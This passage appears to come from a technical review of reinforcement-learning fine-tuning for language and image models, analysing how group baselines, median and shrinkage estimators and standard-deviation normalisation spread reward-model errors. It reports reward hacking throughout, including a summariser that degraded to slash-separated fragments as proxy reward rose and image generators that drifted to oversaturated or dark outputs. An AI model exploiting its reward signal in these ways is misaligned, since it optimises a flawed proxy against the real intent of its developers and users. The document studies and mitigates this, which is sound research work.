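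This result also differs from the theorem. The proof assumes that the new and stored scores agree equally often whether the new response is good or bad, which is generally false. Suppose the policy and the starting model both give good responses 90% of the time and the reward model makes no errors. The expected difference in score is then zero, but the theorem's formula gives 0.144.

Shen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on dialogue, summarization and safety data, with favorable but uneven results. On prompts that test harmlessness, the contrastive method won 32.4% of comparisons with PPO and lost 14.7%, with the rest tied. On the safety data, it won 36.7% and lost 30.6%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and human annotators decided the unclear cases. Two outside reward models gave different estimates of the gain, although they share a training dataset. On dialogue,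 the contrastive method won 54.4% of comparisons with PPO when scored by UltraRM and 77.2% when scored by PairRM.

The dialogue results improved with more stored responses, as one would expect from a noisy baseline. By UltraRM's scores, the method won 49.2% of comparisons with PPO when it used one stored response, 52.4% with three and 54.4% with five. Shen and colleagues also found that PPO's usual division by the running standard deviation of rewards slowed learning, and that removing it improved results. If the PPO runs in the comparison kept that division, part of the method's gain over PPO may come from dropping it.

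### Shrinking toward the batch mean

A per-prompt mean removes the offset but is noisy in small groups, while a batch mean is precise but leaves the offset in. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, combine the two. Their baseline for response $i$ to a prompt is

$$b_i = (1-\kappa)\,\hat\mu_{-i} + \kappa\,\hat\mu_{\text{others}},$$

where $\hat\mu_{-i}$ is the leave-one-out mean for the prompt and $\hat\mu_{\text{others}}$ is the mean reward over all other prompts in the batch. The idea comes from the James–Stein estimator, a result from the 1950s and 1960s. It shows that when someone estimates three or more means at once, pulling the estimates toward a common value can reduce the total squared error.

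The best weight depends on how noisy the per-prompt means are and how much the prompts really differ. With $n$ prompts in the batch,

$$\kappa^\star = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}, \qquad v = \frac{\text{average reward variance within a prompt}}{G-1},$$

where $s$ is the variance of the prompts' expected rewards. The algorithm estimates $v$ and $s$ from the other prompts in the batch, so the baseline remains independent of the response and the expected update stays correct.

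With the shrinkage baseline, a fraction $\kappa$ of the difference between a prompt's offset and the other prompts' average offset remains in that prompt's advantages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured that differences between prompts make up 34% to 64% of the variation in training scores. If the share is in that range, $\kappa$ is between 0.16 and 0.39 with 64 prompts and four responses to each. An offset 2 points above the other prompts' average then adds 0.3 to 0.8 to every advantage for that prompt. With eight responses per prompt, $\kappa$ falls to between 0.07 and 0.21.

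Larger differences between offsets increase $s$ and so reduce $\kappa$, which limits how much of the offset is left over. The typical leftover, $\kappa\sqrt{s}$, is at most half the standard error of the leave-one-out mean. But it has the same sign at every step, whereas the noise it replaces changes sign from group to group, so on prompts with unusually high offsets, training will tend to reinforce whatever the policy samples.

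Zeng, Zhou and colleagues mostly tested the method on tasks with checkable answers, where prompts differ in difficulty but the reward has no Bradley-Terry offset. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. Averaged over five random seeds, accuracy with the shrinkage baseline was 55.2%, 57.3% and 58.9% for two, four and eight responses per prompt, compared with 54.8%, 56.5% and 58.3% for the best of the five other baselines at each group size. Shrinkage reduced the estimated gradient variance by 11% to 67% relative to RLOO, depending on the experiment.

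They also ran one experiment with a reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs, where offsets should be present.

| Benchmark | Before training | RLOO | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard 0.1 | 26.2% | 55.3% | 56.7% |
| Arena-Hard 2.0 | 2.4% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| Creative writing | 5.2% | 20.2% | 23.4% |

The leftover offset evidently did not outweigh the reduction in noise. But the differences are small, and the benchmarks do not show whether either policy exploited the reward model.

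### How one wrong score spreads

When the baseline is computed from a group of responses to the same prompt, an error in one response's score also changes the advantages of the others. For example, suppose four responses have true rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the reward model overscores the last one by 2.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
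| Correct advantage | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Score | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Actual advantage | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +1 |

The error raises the group mean from 0.5 to 1. The worst response now has the only positive advantage, the best response gets no reinforcement, and the second-best response's advantage changes from slightly positive to clearly negative. Ono and colleagues mention that one large error can flip the signs of other advantages in this way.

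With a leave-one-out baseline, an error of $\delta$ in one response's score adds $\delta$ to that response's advantage and subtracts $\delta/(G-1)$ from the advantage of each other response. In this example, the error adds 2 to the fourth response's advantage and subtracts 0.67 from each of the other three.

The policy samples the other responses independently of the overscored one, so the 0.67 comes off good and bad responses alike. For those responses, it only changes the baseline, and its average effect on the gradient is zero because the change doesn't depend on the response it is subtracted from. The 2 points always go to the overscored response, so their effect accumulates over many groups.

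Suppose the policy can give only these four responses, with equal probability and a separate logit for each. On average, the true rewards would change the logits by +0.125, +0.025, −0.025 and −0.125 per sampled response. The increase in the overscored response's own advantage adds 0.375 to its logit and subtracts 0.125 from each of the others, while the error's effect through the baseline adds nothing. The total changes are then 0, −0.1, −0.15 and +0.25. The three correctly scored responses still end up with lower logits than the true rewards would give them, because one response can gain probability only if others lose it. This would happen with any valid baseline.

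Reward errors that spread through the baseline therefore make individual updates noisier, but the effect on each of the other responses is smaller in larger groups. With 16 responses, an overscore of 2 lowers the advantage of each other response by only 0.13. The overscored response's own advantage still rises by 2 under leave-one-out. If the algorithm subtracts the group mean instead, that increase grows slightly with group size, from 1.5 in a group of four to 1.88 in a group of 16.

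With a greedy or stored baseline, an error in a sampled response's score affects only that response, but an error in the baseline response's score shifts the rewards of all samples for the prompt equally. If one of five stored responses is overscored by 2, all contrastive rewards for that prompt are 0.4 lower throughout training, unless the critic learns to compensate.

*MC-GRPO* (2026) addresses the noise by replacing the group mean with the median, which a single extreme score moves much less. The paper shows that in small groups, the sign of a response's advantage often depends on which other responses the policy happened to sample. In an experiment that deliberately flipped advantage signs during GRPO training, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell as the share of flipped signs rose. Using the median reduced the rate of accidental flips in all settings, most of all in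 groups of two and four.

In the example above, the median score is 0.8, which gives advantages of +0.2, −0.2, −0.4 and +1.2. The best response is positive again, but the second-best is still negative, and the overscored response gains more than it did with the mean. Robust averages reduce an outlier's effect on the other responses' advantages, but more of any scoring error stays in the outlier's own advantage. That is useful if a high score is a rare success, but not if it is a mistake. How the median depends on a response's own score also varies with the response's rank, so unlike the group mean, the median can change the expected update by more than a constant factor.

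### Flipped signs as a cause of reward hacking

Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from flipped advantage signs, so they ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage. If a small change is enough, they reduce that response's influence on the policy or reverse it.

Their calculation uses the reward model's final linear layer, which computes the score $w^\top h_j + b$ from a list of features $h_j$. Subtracting the group mean cancels $b$ and leaves

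$$A_j = w^\top(h_j-\bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean of the group's features. Changing the weights from $w$ to $w+d$ changes the advantage by $d^\top(h_j-\bar h)$. For a change of a given length, the effect is largest when $d$ points along $h_j-\bar h$. The shortest change that can bring the advantage to zero therefore has length

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}.$$

Ono and colleagues call this the certified sign-preservation radius, because no smaller change in the weights can flip the sign. The radius is small if the response's score is close to the group mean or its features are far from those of the rest of the group.

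Their method, SignCert-PO, replaces each advantage with its worst case over all weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the actual ones:

$$\tilde A_j = A_j\left(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}\right).$$

This subtracts $\epsilon\,\|h_j-\bar h\|$ from the size of the advantage. A response with a radius below $\epsilon$ gets a negative weight, so the update pushes it in the opposite direction. The algorithm sets $\epsilon$ for each batch so that a chosen share of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, have a radius below it. Because these weights depend on the response, they change the expected update by design, unlike a valid baseline.

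In the overscored group, suppose all four responses are equally far from the mean features, and $\epsilon$ times that distance is 0.5. The formula then changes the second and third advantages from −0.4 and −0.6 to +0.1 and −0.1, which are their correct values. It is undefined for the first response, whose advantage is zero. The overscored response's advantage falls from +1 to +0.5, but training still reinforces that response. Its advantage would become negative only if its features were more than twice as far from the mean.

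The formula can thus correct small advantages whose signs were flipped by one error. It can correct the error itself only if the overscored response is also unusual for the reward model. A firmly learned bias, such as a large bonus for length, can give a response an advantage with the wrong sign and a large radius.

Ono and colleagues illustrate their idea with an eight-action bandit in which overscored responses do look unusual. Two actions have high proxy rewards but negative true rewards, and only these two use certain features. Training on the plain advantages teaches the policy to choose these actions. SignCert-PO gives them low weights because their features are far from the mean, and the policy reaches a high true reward.

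In language models, the evidence suggests that the size of the advantage matters more than feature distance. When Ono and colleagues sorted responses by weight, the size of the advantage varied strongly across the groups, while feature distance was nearly constant. They also tested a version that weights responses by the size of the advantage alone. On summarization with the smallest model, this version won 54.3% of comparisons with reference summaries, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. Most of the improvement over Dr.GRPO therefore did not require identifying unusual responses.

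The radius still contains some information about reward errors. When Ono and colleagues added random noise to all the reward model's parameters, responses with larger radii kept the same advantage sign more often, with a rank correlation of 0.72. These responses were also more likely to have the same advantage sign under the gold model.

### The gold-model tests

Ono and colleagues trained policies on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They trained each proxy reward model on pairs labeled by a gold model. The gold model was an 8-billion-parameter model for the smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The main tests used groups of eight responses. The table gives the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the trained policy's response to a reference response.

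| Task and policy | Before training | Dr.GRPO | Best other defense | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 69.1 (one run) | 72.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 90.0 (one run) | 91.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 (one run) | 48.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

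The other defenses were an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement, a method that keeps the policy close to responses the starting model would give, and a method that penalizes uncertain rewards. Figures without a note are averages over three random seeds.

Dr.GRPO removes every prompt offset exactly, but it still left both AlpacaFarm policies worse than before training. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, its proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed. The policy summarized one post, about letting a girl down gently, as a string of fragments separated by slashes. The share of advantages with the wrong sign also rose during training, and it stayed lower under SignCert-PO. This fits the assumption that flipped signs cause reward hacking but doesn't prove it, because errors of every kind, including wrong signs, would become more common if the policy drifted away from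 the reward model's training data.

Ono and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B experiment with different group sizes, keeping the total number of responses per batch the same, to help separate the overscored response's own gain from the error's spread to the rest of its group through the baseline.

| Group size | Dr.GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.2 | 54.7 |
| 8 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| 16 | 23.2 | 57.4 |

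Dr.GRPO did not do much better with groups of 16 responses than with groups of four, as it should have if noise from the baseline had been the main problem. This result would be expected if the damage came from errors that consistently favor certain responses. However, group sizes of four and 16 were each run only once, and the three runs with groups of eight had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so these experiments could have missed a small effect of group size.

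SignCert-PO also shrinks most advantages, which would make a separate KL penalty relatively stronger. This cannot fully explain the Pythia 1B result, because Ono and colleagues tried KL penalties for Dr.GRPO up to 20 times as strong as the one in the table and chose the penalty with the highest win rate.

### How far the result extends

At the end of training, SignCert-PO scored 60.0% and Dr.GRPO 21.0%, but earlier in training Dr.GRPO had peaked at 55.8% and SignCert-PO at 62.1%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would therefore have removed most of the difference, although finding that peak requires some measure of the true reward.

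Tuning has the same problem, because Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, which a developer without a gold model could not do. SignCert-PO's win rate depends heavily on the share of responses that falls below $\epsilon$. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, it was 20.3% when that share was 10%, no better than Dr.GRPO, and 60.0% when the share was 40%. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, it instead fell from 66.0% at a share of 10% to 53.6% at 50%, and no setting beat Dr.GRPO's 66.9%.

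On the larger summarization models, the differences between SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO are within the variation between seeds. SignCert-PO's gains were largest where the reward model was weakest, but they did not always persist with more preference data. In single runs with Pythia 1B and ten times as many preference pairs, the best setting of SignCert-PO had a win rate of 77.9%, compared with 55.3% for Dr.GRPO. With 20 times as many, Dr.GRPO's win rate was 64.1% and SignCert-PO's was at most 56.1%. Ono and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting in the reward model.

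SignCert-PO also needs a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.001, the smallest in that comparison, the gold reward collapsed under both methods. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better.

The Pythia 1B result holds with two different judges. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred SignCert-PO's summaries to the references in 78.5% of cases and Dr.GRPO's in 28.6%. The rates with Gemma 3, a Google model unrelated to the policies and reward models, were 43.7% and 13.3%. These judges may still share some biases with the gold model.

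Ono and colleagues also tried correcting the reward instead of the advantages, by retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses during training. In a single run, this raised Dr.GRPO from 21.0% to 57.6% with the same group-mean baseline. Combining the retraining with SignCert-PO gave 62.3%.

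## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and then divides by the group's standard deviation. The division changes how much each prompt influences the policy, which subtraction alone does not, because the standard deviation differs between prompts.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to each of two prompts. The reward model scores the responses to the first prompt 0, 1, 2 and 3, and these differences reflect real differences in quality. It scores the responses to the second prompt 5.00, 5.01, 5.02 and 5.03, but all four are equally good, so the differences are entirely reward model error.

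| | Real differences | Pure error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 5.00, 5.01, 5.02, 5.03 |
| Mean subtracted | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| Then divided | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

With only the mean subtracted, the real differences count 100 times as much as the errors. After division, they count the same.

### Equal weight for every prompt

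Let $\sigma(x)$ be the standard deviation of the scores for prompt $x$. In a large group, the expected update is

$$\sum_x \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big],$$

so each prompt gets a weight of $1/\sigma(x)$. The squared advantages in a group always average 1 after division, whether the scores differ by whole points or by hundredths. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but it has little effect unless it is comparable to the spread of the scores. The prompt offset does not affect $\sigma(x)$, so it stays out of the update.

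This reweighting matters because the policy uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose the policy answers each of four prompts with either a short or a long response. A single parameter sets the log-odds of a long response on all four prompts, starting at even odds. On one prompt, the short response is better by 1 point, and the reward model scores both responses correctly. On the other three, the two responses are equally good, but the reward model scores the long one 0.02 points higher.

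With only the mean subtracted, the average update is −0.059, close to the −0.0625 that the true rewards would give. When the groups are large, dividing by the standard deviation as well changes the average update to +0.25, and the policy moves toward long responses until it always writes them. This happens because each prompt now contributes an update of the same size toward whichever response scores higher, so three errors of 0.02 outweigh a real difference of 1. Training with the division no longer maximizes the average proxy reward, which also falls, from 0.13 to 0.015, so this is not reward hacking in the usual sense.

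Equal weighting can also help when a reward model ranks responses correctly but makes the differences between them too small. If the responses scored 5.00 to 5.03 differed as much as those scored 0 to 3, division would restore the right proportions. But the same scores could come from error alone, and division would scale them up just as much.

### What happens to a very large error

Division also limits how large any advantage can be. Let $a$ be the largest advantage in a group. The advantages sum to zero, so the other $G-1$ sum to $-a$, and their squares sum to at least $a^2/(G-1)$. All the squares together sum to $G$, which gives

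$$a^2+\frac{a^2}{G-1}\le G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a\le\sqrt{G-1}.$$

The limit is 1.73 in a group of four, 2.65 in a group of eight and 3.87 in a group of 16. It is slightly lower in implementations that use the sample standard deviation. A response reaches the limit only when all the others in its group have the same score.

Suppose eight responses deserve scores from 0 to 7, and the reward model overscores the worst one. The table shows the overscored response's advantage and the gap between the advantages of the responses that deserve 7 and 1.

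| Overscore | Overscored response, mean subtracted | Gap, mean subtracted | Overscored response, divided | Gap, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.5 | 6 | −1.53 | 2.62 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 2.49 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 84 | 6 | 2.64 | 0.19 |

With subtraction alone, an advantage of 84 would dominate the whole batch. Division protects the other prompts from this error, but it also nearly erases the differences between the advantages of the correctly scored responses in the same group.

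Division therefore reduces the effect of rare, large errors and increases the effect of small ones on prompts where the responses would otherwise score about the same. A slight preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers is an example of a small error. The limit also applies to real successes, so a response that is far better than the rest of its group still gets an advantage of at most 2.65 in a group of eight.

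Dividing by the standard deviation never changes the order of the responses, because it scales every difference within the group by the same positive number. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) point out in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that if a response outscores a better one by exploiting the reward model, GRPO always gives the exploiting response the larger advantage.

In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation preserves which response scored higher but not by how much. Both scores are one standard deviation from their mean, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 10. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note this property in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, which analyzes rewards that compare responses within a group. RLOO and Dr.GRPO keep the size of the difference.

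### When the score is signal plus noise

DARLING is a training method that rewards responses for being both good and different from others in their group. It leaves out the division, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, explain why by splitting the score into two parts, $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$. Here $f_i$ is the response's true utility and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the group's scores is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2$, and after division the signal and the noise have variances of

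$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

These add up to 1 for every prompt. If the responses to a prompt hardly differ in quality, noise fills most of that total.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on each of two prompts, while true quality has a standard deviation of 1 on the first and 0.05 on the second.

| Prompt | Signal before division | Noise before | Signal after | Noise after |
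|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear differences | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Close calls | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio on each prompt. But over both prompts together, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance falls from 50 to 1.5.

This result depends on the noise being about equally large on both prompts. If the noise varied in size between prompts but the spread of true quality did not, division would help. For a prompt with a true standard deviation of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 5, division would reduce the noise standard deviation to 0.98, so the noise would no longer outweigh the signal from well-scored prompts. Whether division helps depends on why the spread differs between prompts, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

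With a conventional reward model, most of the second term, which Li and colleagues call noise, is error that depends on the response, so it does not average out. If the errors on responses of similar quality tend to favor the same feature, such as length, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies a consistent push toward that feature.

### DARLING's ablation

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without the division, using 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, eight responses per prompt, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They made this comparison with three rewards. The first was the reward model's score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group, one using four-word sequences and the other using meaning.

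AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and the figures here are corrected for length. ArenaHard is a similar comparison, and its figures here are for the creative writing prompts. GPT-4o judged both.

| Reward | AlpacaEval, divided | AlpacaEval, not divided | ArenaHard, divided | ArenaHard, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 48.74 | 52.57 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
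| Score × difference in wording | 48.48 | 53.82 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Score × difference in meaning | 51.64 | 55.15 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Dropping the division improved five of the six results. The sixth fell by 0.9 points, well within the benchmark's margin of error of about 3 points. Responses also became more varied, most clearly with the reward for difference in meaning, where the average number of distinct answers to a prompt rose from 3.35 to 5.49.

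The results were consistent across three rewards, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause is less certain. The KL penalty was a separate term, so if the reward model's scores typically had a standard deviation above 1, removing the division also made the penalty relatively weaker. The results also come from a language model judge, which may share some biases with the reward model. A gold model's scores during training would show more directly whether the division increased reward hacking.

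On competition mathematics, where a program checked each answer, the division made almost no difference. Training a base model of 4 billion parameters gave an average accuracy of 23.40% with the division and 23.50% without it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the absence of noise in the rewards. Two simpler reasons also apply, as they do to Mistral's similar result: the divisor hardly varied between prompts (from 0.33 to 0.50 for groups of eight with mixed results), and there was no KL penalty.

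### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The spread of the scores limits how fast a policy can learn from them. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, prove this for rewards with the prompt's expected reward subtracted and no division. Let $g(x)$ be the expected policy gradient for a prompt and $s$ the gradient of a response's log-probability. Their bound is

$$\|g(x)\| \le \sigma(x)\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]}.$$

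This bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because the gradient is the average of the advantage times $s$, and the advantage has standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. A small step of size $\eta$ along this gradient raises the prompt's average score by about $\eta\,\|g(x)\|^2$. If all the differences between a reward model's scores shrink to a tenth of their size, this gain shrinks to a hundredth, or to a tenth relative to the scores' smaller spread. A policy will therefore learn slowly from a reward model that gives responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them all correctly.

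Dividing by $\sigma(x)$ removes it from the bound, so the scale of the scores no longer limits how fast the policy learns. This is useful if small differences in score reflect real differences in quality, but if they are reward model errors, the policy learns the errors just as fast.

*RAGEN-2* also bounds the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimated from $G$ responses by $\sqrt{G}\,\sigma(x)/\sigma_\varepsilon(x)$, where $\sigma_\varepsilon(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward noise. Multiplying a prompt's gradient by a constant scales its signal and noise equally, so giving a low-variance prompt a larger weight makes its update bigger but not more reliable.

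The division also weakens the KL penalty's protection against small errors. Suppose the reference policy gives each of a prompt's two possible responses a probability of one half, and an error makes their scores differ by 0.03. With a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1 and no division, as in RLOO, the reward and the penalty balance when the higher-scoring response has log-odds of $0.03/0.1=0.3$, which is a probability of 57%.

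When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, the balance point no longer depends on the size of the reward difference. Let $q$ be the probability of the lower-scoring response once it has become rare. A group of $G$ contains it with probability about $Gq$, and the reward raises the log-odds of the higher-scoring response by about $q\sqrt{G-1}$ on average. An exact KL penalty lowers them by $\beta q$ times the log-odds. These effects balance when the log-odds are $\sqrt{G-1}/\beta$, or about 26 for groups of eight, so the policy almost always gives the higher-scoring response, even if the reward difference is only 0.00003.

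### Training on the prompts with the most variance

Wang, Gui and colleagues trained language model agents on tasks such as puzzles, navigation and mathematics. They sorted the prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each group. The gradient from the reward was larger for prompts with more variance, while the gradients from the KL penalty and from a term that encourages varied output stayed about the same. Updates on low-variance prompts therefore came mostly from these two terms, which do not depend on whether a response succeeds.

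They solve this by leaving such prompts out of the update instead of enlarging their advantages. At each step, the algorithm ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones until they account for a set share of the total variance, such as 90%. In a separate test, they trained four policies, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by variance. Performance was best with the highest-variance quarter and fell with each quarter below it. This suggests that weighting prompts by $1/\sigma(x)$ favors the least useful ones, at least on these tasks.

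If the division gives low-variance prompts too much weight, filtering them out should help GRPO more than Dr.GRPO. On four tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, filtering raised GRPO's success rate by an average of 2.4 points and Dr.GRPO's by 0.8. But GRPO's larger average gain comes entirely from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Dr.GRPO gained more on the other three tasks combined.

One of the unfiltered results favors dividing by the standard deviation. On FrozenLake, a navigation task with slippery ground, GRPO reached a success rate of 70.9% and Dr.GRPO only 23.2%. Their results on the other tasks were within a point of each other. Dr.GRPO usually also drops GRPO's division by response length, so the standard deviation may not be the cause of the gap on FrozenLake.

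High variance can also occur without a useful signal. When the researchers made movement in FrozenLake more random, filtering stopped helping at randomness levels of 80% and above, because chance then produced much of the variance. A reward model with large errors on some prompts would make the filter fail in the same way.

### The illusory advantage in image models

Reward hacking is easy to see in image generators. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using eight images per prompt and reward models that score each image separately. With HPSv2 as the reward model, scores kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and image quality collapsed around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark.

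Images generated from the same prompt often look alike and get nearly equal scores. Dividing by their small standard deviation turns negligible gaps into large advantages, a problem that the Pref-GRPO paper calls "illusory advantage" and blames for reward hacking. The paper derives a gradient proportional to $1/\sigma$ by treating the centered scores as fixed, but they shrink along with $\sigma$. A tightly clustered group therefore gets an update of ordinary size, which is still far too large if the gaps are errors.

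As evidence, they note that HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and that images deteriorated sooner in training with HPSv2. But the two reward models also have different biases, and none of the comparisons removes the division while keeping the same reward. The experiments show that GRPO exploited these reward models, but not how much of that was due to the division.

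Automatic measures can easily miss the problem. The HPSv2-trained model scored higher than the untrained one on all four measures of image quality, even though its images were oversaturated. Scores fell only on tests of whether the images matched their prompts. On UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark, the score fell from 61.30 to 58.77.

### Win rates as the reward

Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beats in a direct comparison:

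$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}(i\succ j).$$

A second reward model compares the images two at a time. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean win rate and divides by the standard deviation, as before.

This changes both the form of the reward and the model that supplies it. To separate the two effects, Wang, Li and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. GenEval is an independent test of whether images match their prompts.

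| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from those scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Pref-GRPO beats training on scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, but converting the scores accounts for only 0.70 of those points. Most of the improvement came from the model that compares images directly. Wang, Li and colleagues still call relative comparison the key stabilizing factor, because converting the scores also greatly reduced the drift toward dark images. Their evidence for this reduction is sample images, and they do not measure the drift.

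In principle, win rates do not stop small errors from counting as much as real differences. If no scores are tied, the win rates in a group of four are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The group with scores from 0 to 3 and the group with scores from 5.00 to 5.03 therefore get the same win rates, and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for both. Converting scores to win rates has already given every prompt equal weight, so removing the division would no longer help.

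Win rates do reduce the effect of a single extreme score. In the group of eight with one response overscored by 100, that response would get an advantage of 1.53 instead of 2.64. The gap in advantage between the responses that deserve 7 and 1 would go from 0.19 back to its original 2.62. But the overscored response still comes first, and the policy still learns to repeat it. The smaller advantage for the top image may be one reason the converted scores slowed the drift toward dark images.

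Direct comparisons contain some information about reliability, but dividing by the standard deviation removes it. If a comparison model ranks eight images consistently, their win rates have a standard deviation of 0.33. If it picks every winner at random, the standard deviation is typically about 0.19. The division gives random verdicts the same weight as consistent ones, when they would otherwise have a little over half as much.

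Wang, Li and colleagues tested robustness by reversing 10% of the comparisons at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only from 69.46 to 67.92. Random reversals average out over many groups, so this result is little evidence of robustness to a reward model that consistently ranks darker images higher.

Win rates also remove one warning sign of reward hacking, a rising average reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues point out that the win rates in a group always add up to the same total. The average reward therefore stays at one half throughout training, even as the policy exploits the reward model. Developers would have to look for hacking in the original scores or in the outputs.

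### The case for dividing

Since the policy learns slowly from small differences, the division could be a good choice of step size. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) develop this argument in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*. A safe step size depends on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is lower, the algorithm can take larger steps without overshooting. Ge, Liang and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's expected reward is at most a constant times its reward variance, so low-variance prompts can tolerate larger steps.

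From this they derive limits on how large the gradient can remain after a given number of updates. GRPO's limit is the limit for the same algorithm without division, multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation within prompts, so it is lower whenever that average is below 0.4. With pass-or-fail rewards, a prompt has a standard deviation below 0.4 if the policy succeeds less than 20% or more than 80% of the time.

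The proof rests on several conditions:

- The reward is 0 or 1 and always correct, and each question has exactly one correct answer.
- The policy is log-linear, meaning that fixed features of each response determine its probability through adjustable weights.
- The algorithm knows the exact gradient for each prompt.
- Learning from one prompt does not affect the others.

The last condition rules out the example with short and long responses, where a parameter shared by all four prompts caused the damage. Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly unrelated at the start of training but became increasingly related. The condition on rewards matters even more for RLHF, because reaching the highest proxy reward faster helps only if the proxy is right, and the proof assumes that it is.

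For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation gave higher accuracy on the training problems than subtracting the mean alone or dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. The methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation led subtracting the mean alone by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the gap then narrowed.

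With a 7-billion-parameter model, division per prompt no longer did better in the main test. That test used three runs per method on a set of problems that the model could mostly solve already, and the final results with division per prompt, division over the batch and no division differed by no more than the variation between runs. Ge and colleagues explain that few problems still produced mixed results and that these had similar standard deviations, so the choice of divisor mattered little. On a harder training set, division per prompt again did best, but they ran each method only once.

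This null result also shows the limits of the theory, which says a certain factor should be below 1 for GRPO to have an advantage. In a 7-billion-parameter run on the mostly solved problems, that factor stayed below 1 for nearly the whole run and fell to 0.47, yet ordinary GRPO gained nothing measurable on those problems.

The method that did best there, IS-GRPO, keeps the division but samples prompts in proportion to their standard deviation. The two factors cancel on average, so in theory the expected update points in the same direction as without division. A prompt whose scores differ by hundredths would still get a full-sized update when sampled, but the algorithm would rarely sample it. This avoids giving small errors extra weight overall, although Ge and colleagues did not test it with a learned reward model.

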